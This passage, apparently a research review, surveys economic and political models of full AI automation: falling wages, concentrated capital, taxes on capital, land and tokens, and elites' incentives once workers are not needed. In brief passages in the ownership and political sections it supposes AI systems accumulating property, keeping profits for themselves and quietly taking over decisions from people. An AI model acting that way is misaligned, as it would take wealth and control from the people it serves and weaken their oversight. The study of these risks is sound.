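Barnett thinks technological progress may well raise wages faster than scarce resources lower them for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Progress must eventually slow, and scarce resources would then push wages down. Before the industrial revolution, population growth on limited farmland kept most people close to subsistence. But wages could not stay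 below subsistence for long, because some workers would die and the resulting shortage of labor would push wages back up. Machines would remove that floor, since they could keep working at wages too low for people to survive on.

For the next few decades, Barnett is concerned about a different shortage, that of equipment. Companies can copy AI workers quickly, but railways and factories take years to plan and build, so too many workers might share too little equipment. He guesses that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045 and a two in three chance by 2125. He did not derive these numbers from his formula, and they also reflect his judgement about customers who prefer human workers and possible laws to protect workers.

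### How a wage can fall below the price of food

A machine could need much less land than the person whose job it does. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, or roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day. If crops store 1% of the sunlight that reaches them as food, feeding one person takes land that receives 10 kilowatts of sunlight on average. Solar panels that are 20% efficient would generate 2 kilowatts of electricity on the same land. If a machine can do the person's job on 500 watts, it needs only a quarter of that land. An employer would therefore pay the person at most a quarter of the land's rent, which is too little to rent the land needed to grow the person's food.

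This calculation ignores the costs of farming and of equipment, including the panels and the machine itself. Farming costs would make food more expensive. Equipment costs would raise the most that an employer would pay a worker, because the employer would have to buy the equipment to replace them. The result also depends on how much power the machine uses. If it needed 3 kilowatts, the person could earn up to one and a half times the rent and would have enough to eat.

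The example also depends on land being expensive. While land is cheap, equipment makes up most of the cost of a machine worker, and a person paid that much could buy plenty of food. There is enough land for a great many machines. With average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre, panels covering all the world's land would power about 12 trillion of them, or 1,500 for every person alive. But rents near cities and power lines would rise long before all that land was used, and people need land for housing as well as food. Even workers whose pay kept up with the price of food might have to move further out and commute longer.

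When machines compete with workers, the income workers lose goes to the owners of other resources. Under constant returns to scale, where doubling every input doubles output, payments to all the inputs add up to total output. If one more machine worker arrives and earns exactly what it adds, the total left for everyone else stays the same. But existing workers now earn less, so the owners of land and capital must earn more. Restrepo similarly finds that even if land is scarce and wages fall, wages and land income together would still be higher than before. This helps workers who own land or receive some of the rent, but others could be worse off than before.

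### What comparative advantage guarantees

A common reply to such fears is that people would always have something to sell, even to machines that were better at everything. Economists call this comparative advantage. For example, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still hires a secretary, because typing would take time away from operating.

Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The machine gives up five reports for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one, so the person has a comparative advantage in cooking. If there are so many machines that they do some of the cooking as well, a meal will trade for five reports. A person who wants reports can then get five by cooking for an hour and trading the meal, instead of the one they could write in that time.

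But if an hour of the machine's time rents for $2, a meal costs 10 cents to cook, and a person who cooks one meal an hour earns 10 cents. Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from trade, but not that the worker earns enough to live on. Barnett observes that someone who will accept any pay at all can easily find a job. Even that assumes hiring costs nothing, and an employer who has to train and supervise a worker might not hire one whose work is worth only 10 cents an hour.

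The gain is also measured against not trading with machines, given what each person owns, rather than against a world without machines. A farmer who owns her land can refuse to trade and live as she did before, but a tenant farmer may lose the land she rents if a solar company offers her landlord more. Scarce land opens the same gap in Restrepo's argument about a zone without AI.

Restrepo explains why comparative advantage does not mean that machines and people must specialise in different jobs, although some people read it that way. If only people did some of the bottleneck work, the machines' part of the economy would grow while the human part stood still, and there would soon be far too much machine work and too little human work. In trade, a big enough partner makes both goods, and its costs set their prices.

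### The comparison with horses

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief warned that people might lose their role in production as farm horses had lost theirs to the tractor. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses had a comparative advantage in something throughout those years, and farmers could always have found loads for them to pull. But horses ate crops that a farmer with a tractor could use or sell, and farmers stopped breeding replacements once a horse's work was worth less than the cost of keeping it.

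The history of horses also shows why two centuries of rising wages don't prove that wages will keep rising. Demand for horses grew alongside the railways for much of the nineteenth century because horses carried goods to and from the stations. New technology raised the value of horses' work until engines could do nearly all of it. People have fared better than horses so far partly because they can learn new jobs, but under full automation machines can do the new jobs too.

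The comparison with horses is better as a warning about wages than as a prediction of how people will live once the work is gone. Unlike horses, people can own houses, land and shares, draw pensions and, in democracies, vote to tax the owners of machines. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) therefore expect wages to collapse while living standards rise sharply. But most people own little, and votes matter only while governments respect elections.

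### Why wages could rise before they fall

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the transition to full automation by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can. It breaks jobs into very small tasks and assumes that all of them are needed, so doing more of one can't easily make up for doing less of another. In the model, machines first take over the tasks that need the least computation, then harder ones as technology improves.

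In a hospital where machines take over the records, the tests and the cleaning, nurses can concentrate on the tasks that still need a person. The hospital treats more patients, and each nurse becomes more valuable. At this stage capital and labour are gross complements, meaning that adding capital raises the labour share. Eventually, however, too few of these tasks remain to keep all the nurses busy. The rest of the nurses have to compete with machines for work that machines can already do, and every nurse's pay drops to the cost of a machine.

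So wages can collapse while some tasks still need people. In this model, the turning point depends on how much capital there is for each worker. With K units of capital and L units of labour, labour stops being scarce once machines can do a fraction K ÷ (K + L) of all tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there is ten times as much capital as labour, so labour stops being scarce when machines can do 91% of tasks. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, so someone looking at wages at that point would see no sign of the coming fall. Wages start to plunge at around 83% and fall by about 85% in total.

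More capital can put off the collapse, because it makes the remaining workers scarce again. The result over time is a race between automation and investment, and Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, so some always remain | They rise by about 2% a year |
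| Full automation in 20 years | Every task | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Full automation in 5 years | Every task | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail that stays human | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the two scenarios with full automation, output eventually grows by 18% a year, but wages fall and then stay flat. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages settle at a little over a third of their starting level, which is what a worker in the model would earn if no task had ever been automated. Wages at that level still satisfy Restrepo's guarantee, so the guarantee offers little protection to workers who already benefit from machines.

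These simulations hold general technology constant and include no fixed factor. If a fixed resource such as minerals receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour is no longer scarce after 25 years. In another version, machines also do research, and wages recover from the collapse and rise ever faster. Korinek and Suh think fixed resources and automated research are both likely to matter, but they don't combine them in one model. The long-run path of wages depends on which has the stronger effect, and nobody knows which does.

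If people differ in the hardest task they can do, automation reaches the least skilled first, and a shrinking group at the top may earn more and more while everyone else competes with machines. Restrepo finds that the speed of the change depends on whether compute or software is the constraint. If compute is scarce, companies automate jobs gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but the software doesn't exist yet, each breakthrough can suddenly automate a profession's work. The last people with a skill that machines lack may earn a large premium, but they lose it as soon as software can match that skill.

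### A falling share with rising pay

Pay can rise while the labour share falls, as recent American figures show. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that the automation behind a falling share can raise wages. The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker. If automation cuts the share by 10% but raises output per worker by 20%, the wage rises by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). For a given amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at a particular labour share, and any share above that means lower wages.

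Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is above this level in all 12 of the industrialised countries they studied. They attribute about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the decline in the labour share. In the other 11 countries taken together, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

These estimates are less secure than the general point. Their formula includes the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so the result can depend on whether capital is measured in dollars or thousands of dollars. They also assume that markets are competitive and that new technology or investment causes labor's share to fall. If the share falls because large companies use their market power to hold down pay, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall with it.

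The estimates also don't apply to full automation. In the model behind them, a labour share of zero means a wage of zero, so beyond some point a lower share must hurt workers. The stage of rising wages in Korinek and Suh's scenarios can look just like the history that Autor and Kausik describe, with pay going up as the labour share goes down. Good wage figures today are therefore weak evidence that wages would not collapse once the last tasks are automated.

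### Work that people want from other people

Wages might hold up better if customers still wanted people to do some things. People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers have been stronger for decades. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society keeps for people, such as those of priests and judges. If there are enough nostalgic jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even after machines could do all the work.

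Even a small share of spending on services that only people could provide could have a large effect on pay. If customers spent 5% of all income on such services, the workers would receive that 5% however many machines there were, and their pay would rise with the economy. If wages had originally been 60% of income, total pay would return to its old level once the economy had grown twelvefold. Restrepo's ceiling on wages would not apply, because compute cannot replace these workers when customers are paying for a person to do the work.

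Restrepo doubts that many customers would insist on a human. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. Most surely wouldn't, and people would probably also choose the better machine in much of medicine, teaching and therapy, where they mainly want to get better or learn something. His argument is weaker for a wedding, a football match or a confession, where another person's presence is a large part of what people want. But chess supports only a small number of professionals, and live sport may not need many more people than it employs now.

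Korinek and Suh give two reasons why nostalgic jobs might not last. Machines could become so much fairer than human judges that letting a person decide anyone's freedom would be hard to defend. Robots could also become so lifelike that customers couldn't tell them from people. A robot priest, for example, might be designed to make occasional mistakes so that it seemed human. Labels and licences could help customers tell the difference, if they cared enough to check.

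Governments could also reserve work for people or slow automation down. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would leave automation alone for 14 years and then restrict it, so wages would keep rising instead of collapsing. The country would lose little output at first but eventually almost all of what it could have produced. It might therefore be cheaper to automate and pay people out of the proceeds, if a government could be trusted to keep paying.

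Without such limits, people who sell services would depend on customers with money. Workers could sell haircuts and music to one another, but they would still have to buy food and electricity from whoever owned the land and machines, so some of those owners would have to want haircuts and music too. There would be many such customers if ownership were widespread, but there might be very few if a handful of people or companies owned nearly everything and put most of their income into more machines.

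## Economic models of ownership, taxes and transfers

People who can't live on wages would have to live on what they own or on what a government pays them. The money would exist, because the income that workers lose would go to the owners of machines and land. But most people own little of either, so their incomes would depend on whether small owners can keep up with large ones, and on how much of the owners' income a government can tax and share out.

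### Why wealth might stop spreading

In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until war or heavy taxation interrupts it. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, argues that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.

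In the past, they think, accumulating capital did not keep raising owners' share of income, because each addition earned less than the last and made workers more valuable. A worker who already has two hammers, for example, gains little from a third. Suppose an economy's total income is 100, of which owners receive 30 as a 5% return on capital of 600. They then double their capital, and the return falls steadily to 2% as they do so. Owners now receive only 24. Total income rises to about 121, so wages rise from 70 to 97 and the capital share falls from 30% to 20%. Economists call capital and labour gross complements when adding capital lowers the capital share, as it does here.

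A shortage of workers would not limit machines that can work without people. If the return fell only to 4%, owners would receive 48 and the capital share would rise to 38%. Capital and labour are then gross substitutes, meaning that adding capital raises the capital share. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies as evidence that the two have been complements so far, at least in the United States. They expect full automation to make them substitutes, after which the richest savers could keep getting richer relative to everyone else indefinitely. Their claim is about shares, and they accept that wages might still be high.

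Growiec and colleagues take their American Gini coefficients from this essay: 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the shares, and the poorer half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, income would be as unequal as wealth is now, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.75. The highest ever recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect a figure above 0.75, because about half of what poorer Americans own is housing, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Still, someone without a job who owns a house and has paid off the mortgage doesn't need money for rent.

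### Unequal returns

Large investors can earn higher returns than small ones because finding and checking good investments costs about the same whether someone invests a thousand dollars or a billion. Many fast-growing companies also stay private, which keeps most people from buying their shares. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

Small differences in returns add up. Suppose one household has $10 million and another has $100,000, a gap of 100 to 1. The richer household earns 7% a year, the poorer one earns 5%, and both reinvest everything. After 50 years the gap is about 257 to 1:

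100 × (1.07 ÷ 1.05)^50 ≈ 257

The poorer household would have about $1.15 million by then, more than eleven times what it started with. But it would need something else to live on, because 5% of $100,000 is $5,000 a year. If both households earned 5% and the poorer one spent two-fifths of its return, the gap would reach about 262 to 1.

People whose parents spent the family fortune have still been able to build wealth by working and saving, but full automation would remove that option. Poor countries would also lose an advantage. They have been able to grow quickly by importing machines for workers who had few, but if machines didn't need workers, a country's income would depend mainly on the capital it already had. AI could help small investors by giving them better advice or making it cheaper to pool their savings. Trammell and Patel think this might narrow the gap in returns between small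 and large investors but probably would not close it.

### Depreciation and the cost of taxing capital

Capital can take nearly all income only if people keep adding to it after it has become abundant. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that they would. Investors stop buying machines when the return no longer covers wear, obsolescence and the reward they want for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return after that loss, a $100,000 machine has to bring in at least $33,000 a year. Returns might fall below that level when capital's share of income reached 70% or 80%, and the share would then stop rising.

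Obsolescence may limit capital's share of income less than Albrecht suggests. Chips lose value quickly because next year's chips do more for the same money, so an owner who keeps replacing them gets more computing power without spending more. But workers would still be better off if capital's share stopped at 80% than if it reached 100%. If the economy were three times as large, workers would earn as much in total from a 20% share as they do now from 60%.

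Albrecht also objects to Trammell and Patel's remedy, a high and progressive worldwide tax on capital. If savers insist on earning 4% after tax and a government takes 20% of the return, they need 5% before tax. They therefore let the stock of machines shrink until scarcity pushes the return up to 5%. Workers with fewer machines produce less, so their wages fall.

A tax on capital income can reduce wages by more than it raises in revenue. For example, Barnett's production formula without land can describe an economy in which capital receives 80 out of a total income of 100 and workers receive 20. If we ignore depreciation, a 20% tax on capital income eventually shrinks the capital stock by about two-thirds. Wages fall to about 8, and the tax raises between 6 and 7. Even if workers received all the revenue, they would have about 15, less than the 20 they had before the tax.

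This result assumes that savers would rather spend their money than accept a lower return, and that they have had many years to adjust. It also assumes that machines make workers more productive. In Restrepo's formula, which adds the work of people and machines together, having fewer machines leaves the wage unchanged. A capital tax would then slow growth without reducing wages, and people without jobs would have no wages to lose. Albrecht's warning therefore applies best to the transition, when most people still work and machines still help them. Trammell and Patel accept that a capital tax would reduce growth, and expect the reduction to be greater under full automation than it is today.

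### Whether property would survive, and whether shares matter

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but he finds the assumptions implausible. They require people to remain the main owners of capital and make sensible decisions about it, even though AI systems would be far better at investing. They also require courts to protect private property on any scale, even after its owners have become useless to the economy and the army.

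Zvi expects AI systems to end up with nearly all property if the law lets them own it. His objection applies to small owners as much as to billionaires, though it isn't evidence that property would collapse. Someone who plans to live on shares depends on courts and police, just as someone on a basic income depends on the government's budget.

Zvi also asks why people who live comfortably should care that others own galaxies. If the economy grew a hundredfold, a 1% tax on all income, shared equally, would pay everyone today's average income. Even very unequal societies could therefore afford to make everyone prosperous, if growth came in time and land stayed affordable.

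Patel thinks extreme inequality would be hard to justify even if everyone lived well. Zvi disagrees, but he accepts that inequality is worrying because people can use great wealth to gain political power. Owners who controlled the government could abolish the 1% tax.

### Whether companies need human customers

A company can't profit by paying for its own sales, which undermines the more hopeful argument that companies will have to keep people solvent because they need customers. If a carmaker gives someone $30,000 and they spend it all on one of its cars, the company has its money back but has lost a car. Owners as a group would face the same problem, since they would get back only the money they had given away and would have fewer goods.

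Companies could also sell more to each other. Households, governments and foreigners buy finished goods, but so do companies when they invest in new machines and buildings. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output, of which households buy 70 and companies buy 30 as investment. After automation it produces 1,000. Households buy only 20, and companies buy the other 980 as robots, mines, power stations and data centres. Total sales have risen tenfold, although households consume less than a third of what they did before.

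Money can circulate among companies without any of it being paid to workers. For example, an AI-run mining company buys robots, the robot maker uses the revenue to build a factory, and the factory's builder buys metal from the mining company. The companies' owners might eventually spend some of the profits on consumption, but they could also keep reinvesting for growth or power. An AI system that controlled its own profits might spend nothing on consumer goods.

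Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, includes several of these other uses of output in a formal model. Leaving out taxes, total output is the sum of four parts:

Output = household consumption + replacement of worn-out capital + the cost of automating + profits from automation that go to owners outside the country's households

In his unfavourable scenario, automation hits low-skilled work hard, makes old equipment obsolete and benefits only a few owners. Households consume less than they would have without automation, yet companies still sell everything they make. In a more favourable scenario, where productivity grows faster and more households own a share of the profits, consumption rises.

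Companies sell everything they make in both scenarios because Bayraktar assumes that prices adjust until they do. We therefore can't use his model to judge whether a sudden loss of wages would cause a recession. It easily could, because shops and food companies would lose customers before anyone had built enough robot factories to replace the lost spending. Those companies would have good reason to support payments to households, but only until other buyers replaced them. The need for customers therefore can't guarantee people an income in the long run.

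### Basic income and basic capital

If companies won't support people voluntarily, governments would have to tax or share the companies' earnings. Growiec and colleagues compare the main ways of doing so in a single model, where production needs both thinking, which people or AI can supply, and physical capital such as robots, chips and buildings. Companies can copy AI software onto any machine able to run it, so under full automation the machines become the scarce input. Physical capital's share of income then rises towards 100%, while the shares going to human work and AI software fall towards zero.

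A universal basic income is a regular unconditional payment to everyone. It doesn't change the gap in dollars between rich and poor unless the rich pay more of its cost, so its effect on inequality depends on the tax that funds it. Cash trials can show how people respond to such a payment, but not whether a country could fund it without taxing wages.

The payment also has to grow. Suppose a government pays everyone $10,000 a year when the average income is $50,000. If average income grows by 20% a year for 20 years, it reaches about $1.9 million, and an unchanged payment falls from 20% of the average to about 0.5%. Linking the payment to wages would not help much if wages lagged behind the rest of the economy. Growiec and colleagues therefore want to link it to capital income, which would eventually make up nearly all income. A payment that kept up with the prices of food and housing would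 cover subsistence, but people would need the link to capital income to share in the growth.

Universal basic capital gives everyone an ownership stake. In one proposal, large companies would hand over part of their shares to a public fund that pays everyone equally. The oil funds of Alaska and Norway are partial precedents. People could not trade their stakes, because otherwise those who needed money would sell and ownership would soon become concentrated again. Payments would automatically rise and fall with profits.

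Of the policies Growiec and colleagues compare, only basic capital changes who owns the machines. They suspect that a yearly capital tax would give owners more reason to hide their wealth, move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments. But a government could still take back the stakes people receive as basic capital, and the model doesn't cover the political question of whether governments would keep paying either benefit.

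### What a government could tax

In the long run under full automation, Growiec and colleagues expect the policies to compare as follows. Each tax pays for a basic income.

| Policy | Effect on income inequality | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Basic capital | Lower | Owners have to give up part of their companies |
| Tax on capital or compute | Lower | Investment can move abroad |
| Permits to build robots or compute | Lower | Inspectors have to find every site |
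| Tax on land or energy | Probably lower, by less | These may earn only a small share of income |
| Tax on consumption | Probably lower, by less | It misses income that owners or AI systems reinvest |
| Tax on AI use | Little or no change | AI software earns a shrinking share of income |

Capital can move between countries more easily as returns rise, because investors can reinvest their profits elsewhere instead of moving what they already own. Suppose two countries start with equal amounts of capital, and one raises its taxes. If capital earns 5% a year and investors put all the profits from both countries into the lower-tax one, that country will have twice as much capital as the other after a little over eight years. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes about seven months. Robot factories would also be easier to locate abroad because they would not need to be near skilled workers.

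Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to set capital taxes together. That may become harder, because a tax haven with many robots could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Requiring permits to build data centres and robots would make evasion more difficult, but companies could still build in a country that didn't require permits.

Land can't move, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But a government can't collect more than the land earns, and Trammell and Patel put the share of income from natural resources at about 5% or less. Their estimate leaves out the value of city locations. Even so, if the economy grew twelvefold, 5% of its income would give everyone 60% of today's average income. If scarce land pushed wages down, as Barnett fears, land's share of income would rise, and a land tax would raise more money when people needed it. A land tax could therefore support people's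 living standards even if it did little to reduce inequality.

A consumption tax doesn't penalise saving, which makes it attractive during the transition. But owners who live modestly and reinvest the rest of their income would pay little, and AI systems that bought only machines might pay nothing.

### Taxes on tokens

Several American proposals would tax AI use directly, often by the token, a small piece of text that a language model reads or writes. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) describes a number of them. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token, and the Michigan Senate candidate Mallory McMorrow wants a token tax to finance a workers' fund. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed adding 10% to what customers pay for tokens and setting the money aside for displaced workers. Dario Amodei has suggested a 3% levy on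 revenue from the use of AI models.

A fixed charge per token would be hard to set. Companies decide how their models divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the number of tokens without the models doing less work. Prices have also fallen by a factor of about 200 a year, according to Dave Friedman, a critic of Cuban's plan. A charge of $1 per million tokens would add 10% to a price of $10. If the price fell to 5 cents, the same charge would be twenty times the price.

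Weinberg's and Amodei's percentage taxes avoid this problem, although they would raise less money if prices fell faster than use grew. Friedman also objects that a tax on American providers would help foreign ones. Growiec and colleagues think a token tax could reduce inequality in the short run, because few people own AI companies. They think the tax would matter less as AI software became abundant and its share of income fell.

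### When foreigners or AI systems own the machines

The comparison so far assumes that the owners live in the country that wants to tax them. Growiec and colleagues treat property that AI systems control in the same way as property that foreigners own, because in both cases the income doesn't reach the country's people. If R is the total income from capital, z is the fraction that foreigners or AI systems own, and t is the tax rate, then people receive:

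(1 − t) × (1 − z) × R

With R at 1,000, z at 75% and t at 20%, people keep 200 as owners and their government collects another 50 from them. The remaining 750 goes elsewhere unless the government can tax it first. Inequality among people might even fall if the richest lost the most, so a lower Gini coefficient would not always be good news. Other governments can negotiate with a foreign owner's government, but an AI system acting for itself might not have one.

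Wossnig simulates the version of this problem with human owners. His model follows 2,000 households, along with companies, a government and the rest of the world, for 600 periods. Every payment has a recipient, so money can't appear from nowhere or vanish. Some households persistently earn higher returns than others. A few households die each period, and poorer new households replace them.

With no taxes, the Gini coefficient for household wealth settles at about 0.63. It rises to 0.75 if returns vary more between households and falls to 0.44 if they vary less. This supports Trammell and Patel's view that unequal returns matter, although in the simulation inequality levels off because of the newcomers. An income tax that pays for a basic income leaves the coefficient at 0.58, while a yearly wealth tax reduces it to about 0.15. A 1% wealth tax achieves most of that reduction.

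The wealth tax looks so effective partly because households hand shares to the government at book value, without having to sell them or pushing down their price. Wossnig calls the size of the effect an upper bound. The government also keeps much of what it collects and builds up a fund worth five to seven years of the country's output, which makes the state a very large owner even as households become more equal. The comparison is also a little unfair to basic income, which may raise what people can spend more than what they own.

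A second version of the model covers countries that import AI. A company abroad charges a country such as Britain a licence fee for its AI, equal to about 13% of national output. Corporate tax doesn't apply to the fee because it counts as a business cost, and a tax on residents' wealth doesn't apply to the foreign owner. The owner uses the money to buy shares in the importing country's companies and eventually holds about 70% of that country's capital.

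In the simulation, a 15% tax on income from robots raises revenue equal to 1.5% of output and reduces the foreign stake only to 64%, because most of the lasting profit comes from AI models. A 10% levy on AI revenue earned in the country raises 3.7% of output and reduces the stake to 51%. A 30% tax on licence fees sent abroad, with the proceeds paid to residents, reduces it to 40%, but tax treaties usually limit such taxes to much lower rates. The owner can escape these levies by recording the revenue in a low-tax country, but not by moving the computers abroad.

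These results depend heavily on one author's assumptions. Wossnig chose the size of the licence fee by analogy with the profit margins of other dominant companies, but AI companies were still losing money when he wrote. If the owner spent all its fees on imported goods and bought no shares, foreign ownership would fall to zero, but the importing country's output would be about 30% lower. Machines and workers within each part of the economy also remain gross complements, so the model does not cover the world that Trammell and Patel describe. Wossnig presents his results as a ranking of taxes under stated conditions, which is a reasonable way to read them.

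Wossnig's ranking also conflicts with that of Growiec and colleagues. They expect the lasting income to go to the owners of chips and robots rather than software, because anyone who has the software can copy it. Wossnig expects competition to wipe out the profits on machines, while a few companies keep charging licence fees for the best models. When he instead assumes strong competition between models, those fees disappear, along with the tax revenue from them. A government that doesn't know which of these will happen would be safer taxing both the machines and the revenue from AI than taxing only one.

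## Political models of states that no longer need workers

A government could tax the machines and support everyone, but only as long as its leaders wanted to. Once the state no longer needed people's work, they would have little to bargain with except votes, other people's goodwill and the threat of revolt. Political models differ on how much support people could then expect.

### Why institutions serve people

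Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures mostly give people roughly what they want, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people's work. Even a dictator who wants modern factories needs engineers, and so has to invest in schools. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of investment helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations.

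Every society so far has depended on people's work, which makes this dependence easy to overlook. Even the cruellest regimes have needed people, which limited how badly they could treat them before the system collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit would disappear if machines did the work, and that people's deliberate efforts to exert influence would become less effective too. A vote counts for more when voters could also bring the country to a halt by striking, and a boycott hurts a company only if its customers have money to spend.

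Taxes on employment made up just over 67% of American government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British revenue, according to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* A government that depends on taxes from millions of workers has a reason to keep them in work, and it can displease any one of them without risking much revenue. If three AI companies paid half of all taxes, displeasing even one could put a large share of revenue at risk. Dorrell warns that such a government might answer to a narrow group of corporate interests even while it shared some of their profits with the public.

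People could also lose control of the law. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still hold office but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. Citizens might then need their own AI systems to understand the law. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar outcome, in which people still vote and parliaments still approve budgets, but AI systems have already made the important decisions.

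### How the damage could spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and public opinion can influence one another for harm as easily as for good. Voters could use the state to correct the economy, and public opinion could correct the state, but companies can also use their money to shape both. Tobacco companies spent decades influencing the law and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could do the same, win laws that let them replace more workers, and spend the extra profit on more lobbying.

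A remedy for one problem can make another worse. A basic income would replace lost wages, but people would then depend for money on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. If officials tried to protect the public from manipulative AI-made media, they would gain power over what everyone reads. More direct democracy would give people more control over the government, but also give more power to anyone who could manipulate public opinion.

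Culture matters in this argument because ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with their communities. If AI systems wrote, recommended and even read much of what circulated, a harmful ideology could survive without healthy human followers. This is the most speculative part of the argument, but even a weaker version would be worrying, because voters can hardly defend their interests if the companies and officials they need to restrain control most of what they hear.

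These effects could arise without a conspiracy, through managers, ministers and customers each making a sensible choice to rely on AI a little more. Voters would then have no one to blame. But Kulveit and colleagues describe the effects without measuring them, so we can't tell from their paper whether the harmful ones would outweigh people's attempts to correct them.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and his co-author Rudolf Laine put more weight on what powerful people want. Their "intelligence curse" is named after the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people badly. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people make money for them and can threaten their hold on power. AI that replaced workers would remove the financial reason and could weaken the political one.

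Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's education and later collects $400,000 more in tax because of it. The spending pays for itself even if no minister cares about the child. If the graduate can never find paid work, the government collects no extra tax and the education is only an expense. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would have no financial reason to pay them. Drago and Laine expect governments' incentives to be worse than in oil states, because oil runs out and rulers there still need workers to extract it and guards to protect them.

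On this account, a country with strong elections and an honest civil service might escape the curse, because its leaders would have to share the wealth or lose office. Kulveit and colleagues are less sure that good leaders would be enough. Even unselfish leaders could lose control, because they might no longer understand the systems they were supposed to direct, and countries that handed more decisions to AI might outcompete theirs.

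### What a threat of revolt is worth

Economists have a formal model of how people's ability to threaten the powerful can win them support. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote, although the new voters were likely to tax them, because the elites feared revolution and couldn't always prevent it with money alone. Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes there rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927.

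In their model, poor people can threaten a revolt only in some years. An elite that pays them in those years can stop once the threat has passed, and everyone knows this. Giving poor people the vote is a more credible promise because it also lets them set taxes in years when they can't threaten a revolt.

Suppose a poor person earns 10 a year, but would get 15 a year under the highest workable taxes and 13 a year after a revolution. If the elite keeps power and pays the extra 5 only in dangerous years, and one year in five is dangerous, the person averages 11 and would gain by revolting. With the vote, they would get 15 every year and have no reason to revolt. If four years in five were dangerous, they would average 14 without the vote, so the elite could prevent a revolution through payments alone. A constant threat of revolt therefore makes the vote less likely. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest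 that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, set up a welfare state.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the paper. One difficulty with the original result is that people may accept money during one threat if they expect to get the vote at the next, which gives the elite a reason to keep delaying reform. Acemoglu and Robinson think fear was the main reason for giving poorer people the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, but that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also contributed.

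A simpler calculation shows what automation could do to the threat. Suppose a revolt would succeed with probability p and destroy a share m of the economy's output, Y. If successful rebels take everything that is left and failed ones get nothing, people will keep the peace as long as they receive at least:

p × (1 − m) × Y

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that every revolt succeeds, so p is an addition to their model. The following figures are an illustration, with m at 0.3:

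| Chance of success | Output | Payment needed | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| 2% | 100 | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| 2% | 10,000 | 140 | 1.4% |
| 0.02% | 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.014% |

If keeping everyone alive costs 20, a payment of 35 is enough and a payment of 1.4 means starvation. A hundredfold increase in output raises the 1.4 to 140. That is seven times what people need and more than the whole economy once produced. So even a weak threat could secure prosperity in a very rich economy, provided food and land did not become more expensive. But if the chance of success also fell a hundredfold, growth would give people no protection. None of these payments would give people influence over collective decisions, or security if the odds changed again.

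Automated police and soldiers would lower p. A general who orders human soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider that some may refuse because they have relatives in it, a risk that drones would remove. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let a government predict unrest and break it up before it creates any pressure.

Automation could also affect the other numbers. If AI systems obeyed only their owners, rebels who captured a data centre might gain very little. With m at 0.9 and output at 100, a revolt with a 50% chance of success would be worth only 5. Punishing failed rebels would also lower the payment. If they expected to lose another 10, rulers facing a 50% chance of defeat could pay 30 instead of 35, and rulers facing a 2% chance could pay nothing.

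### How well threats explain support today

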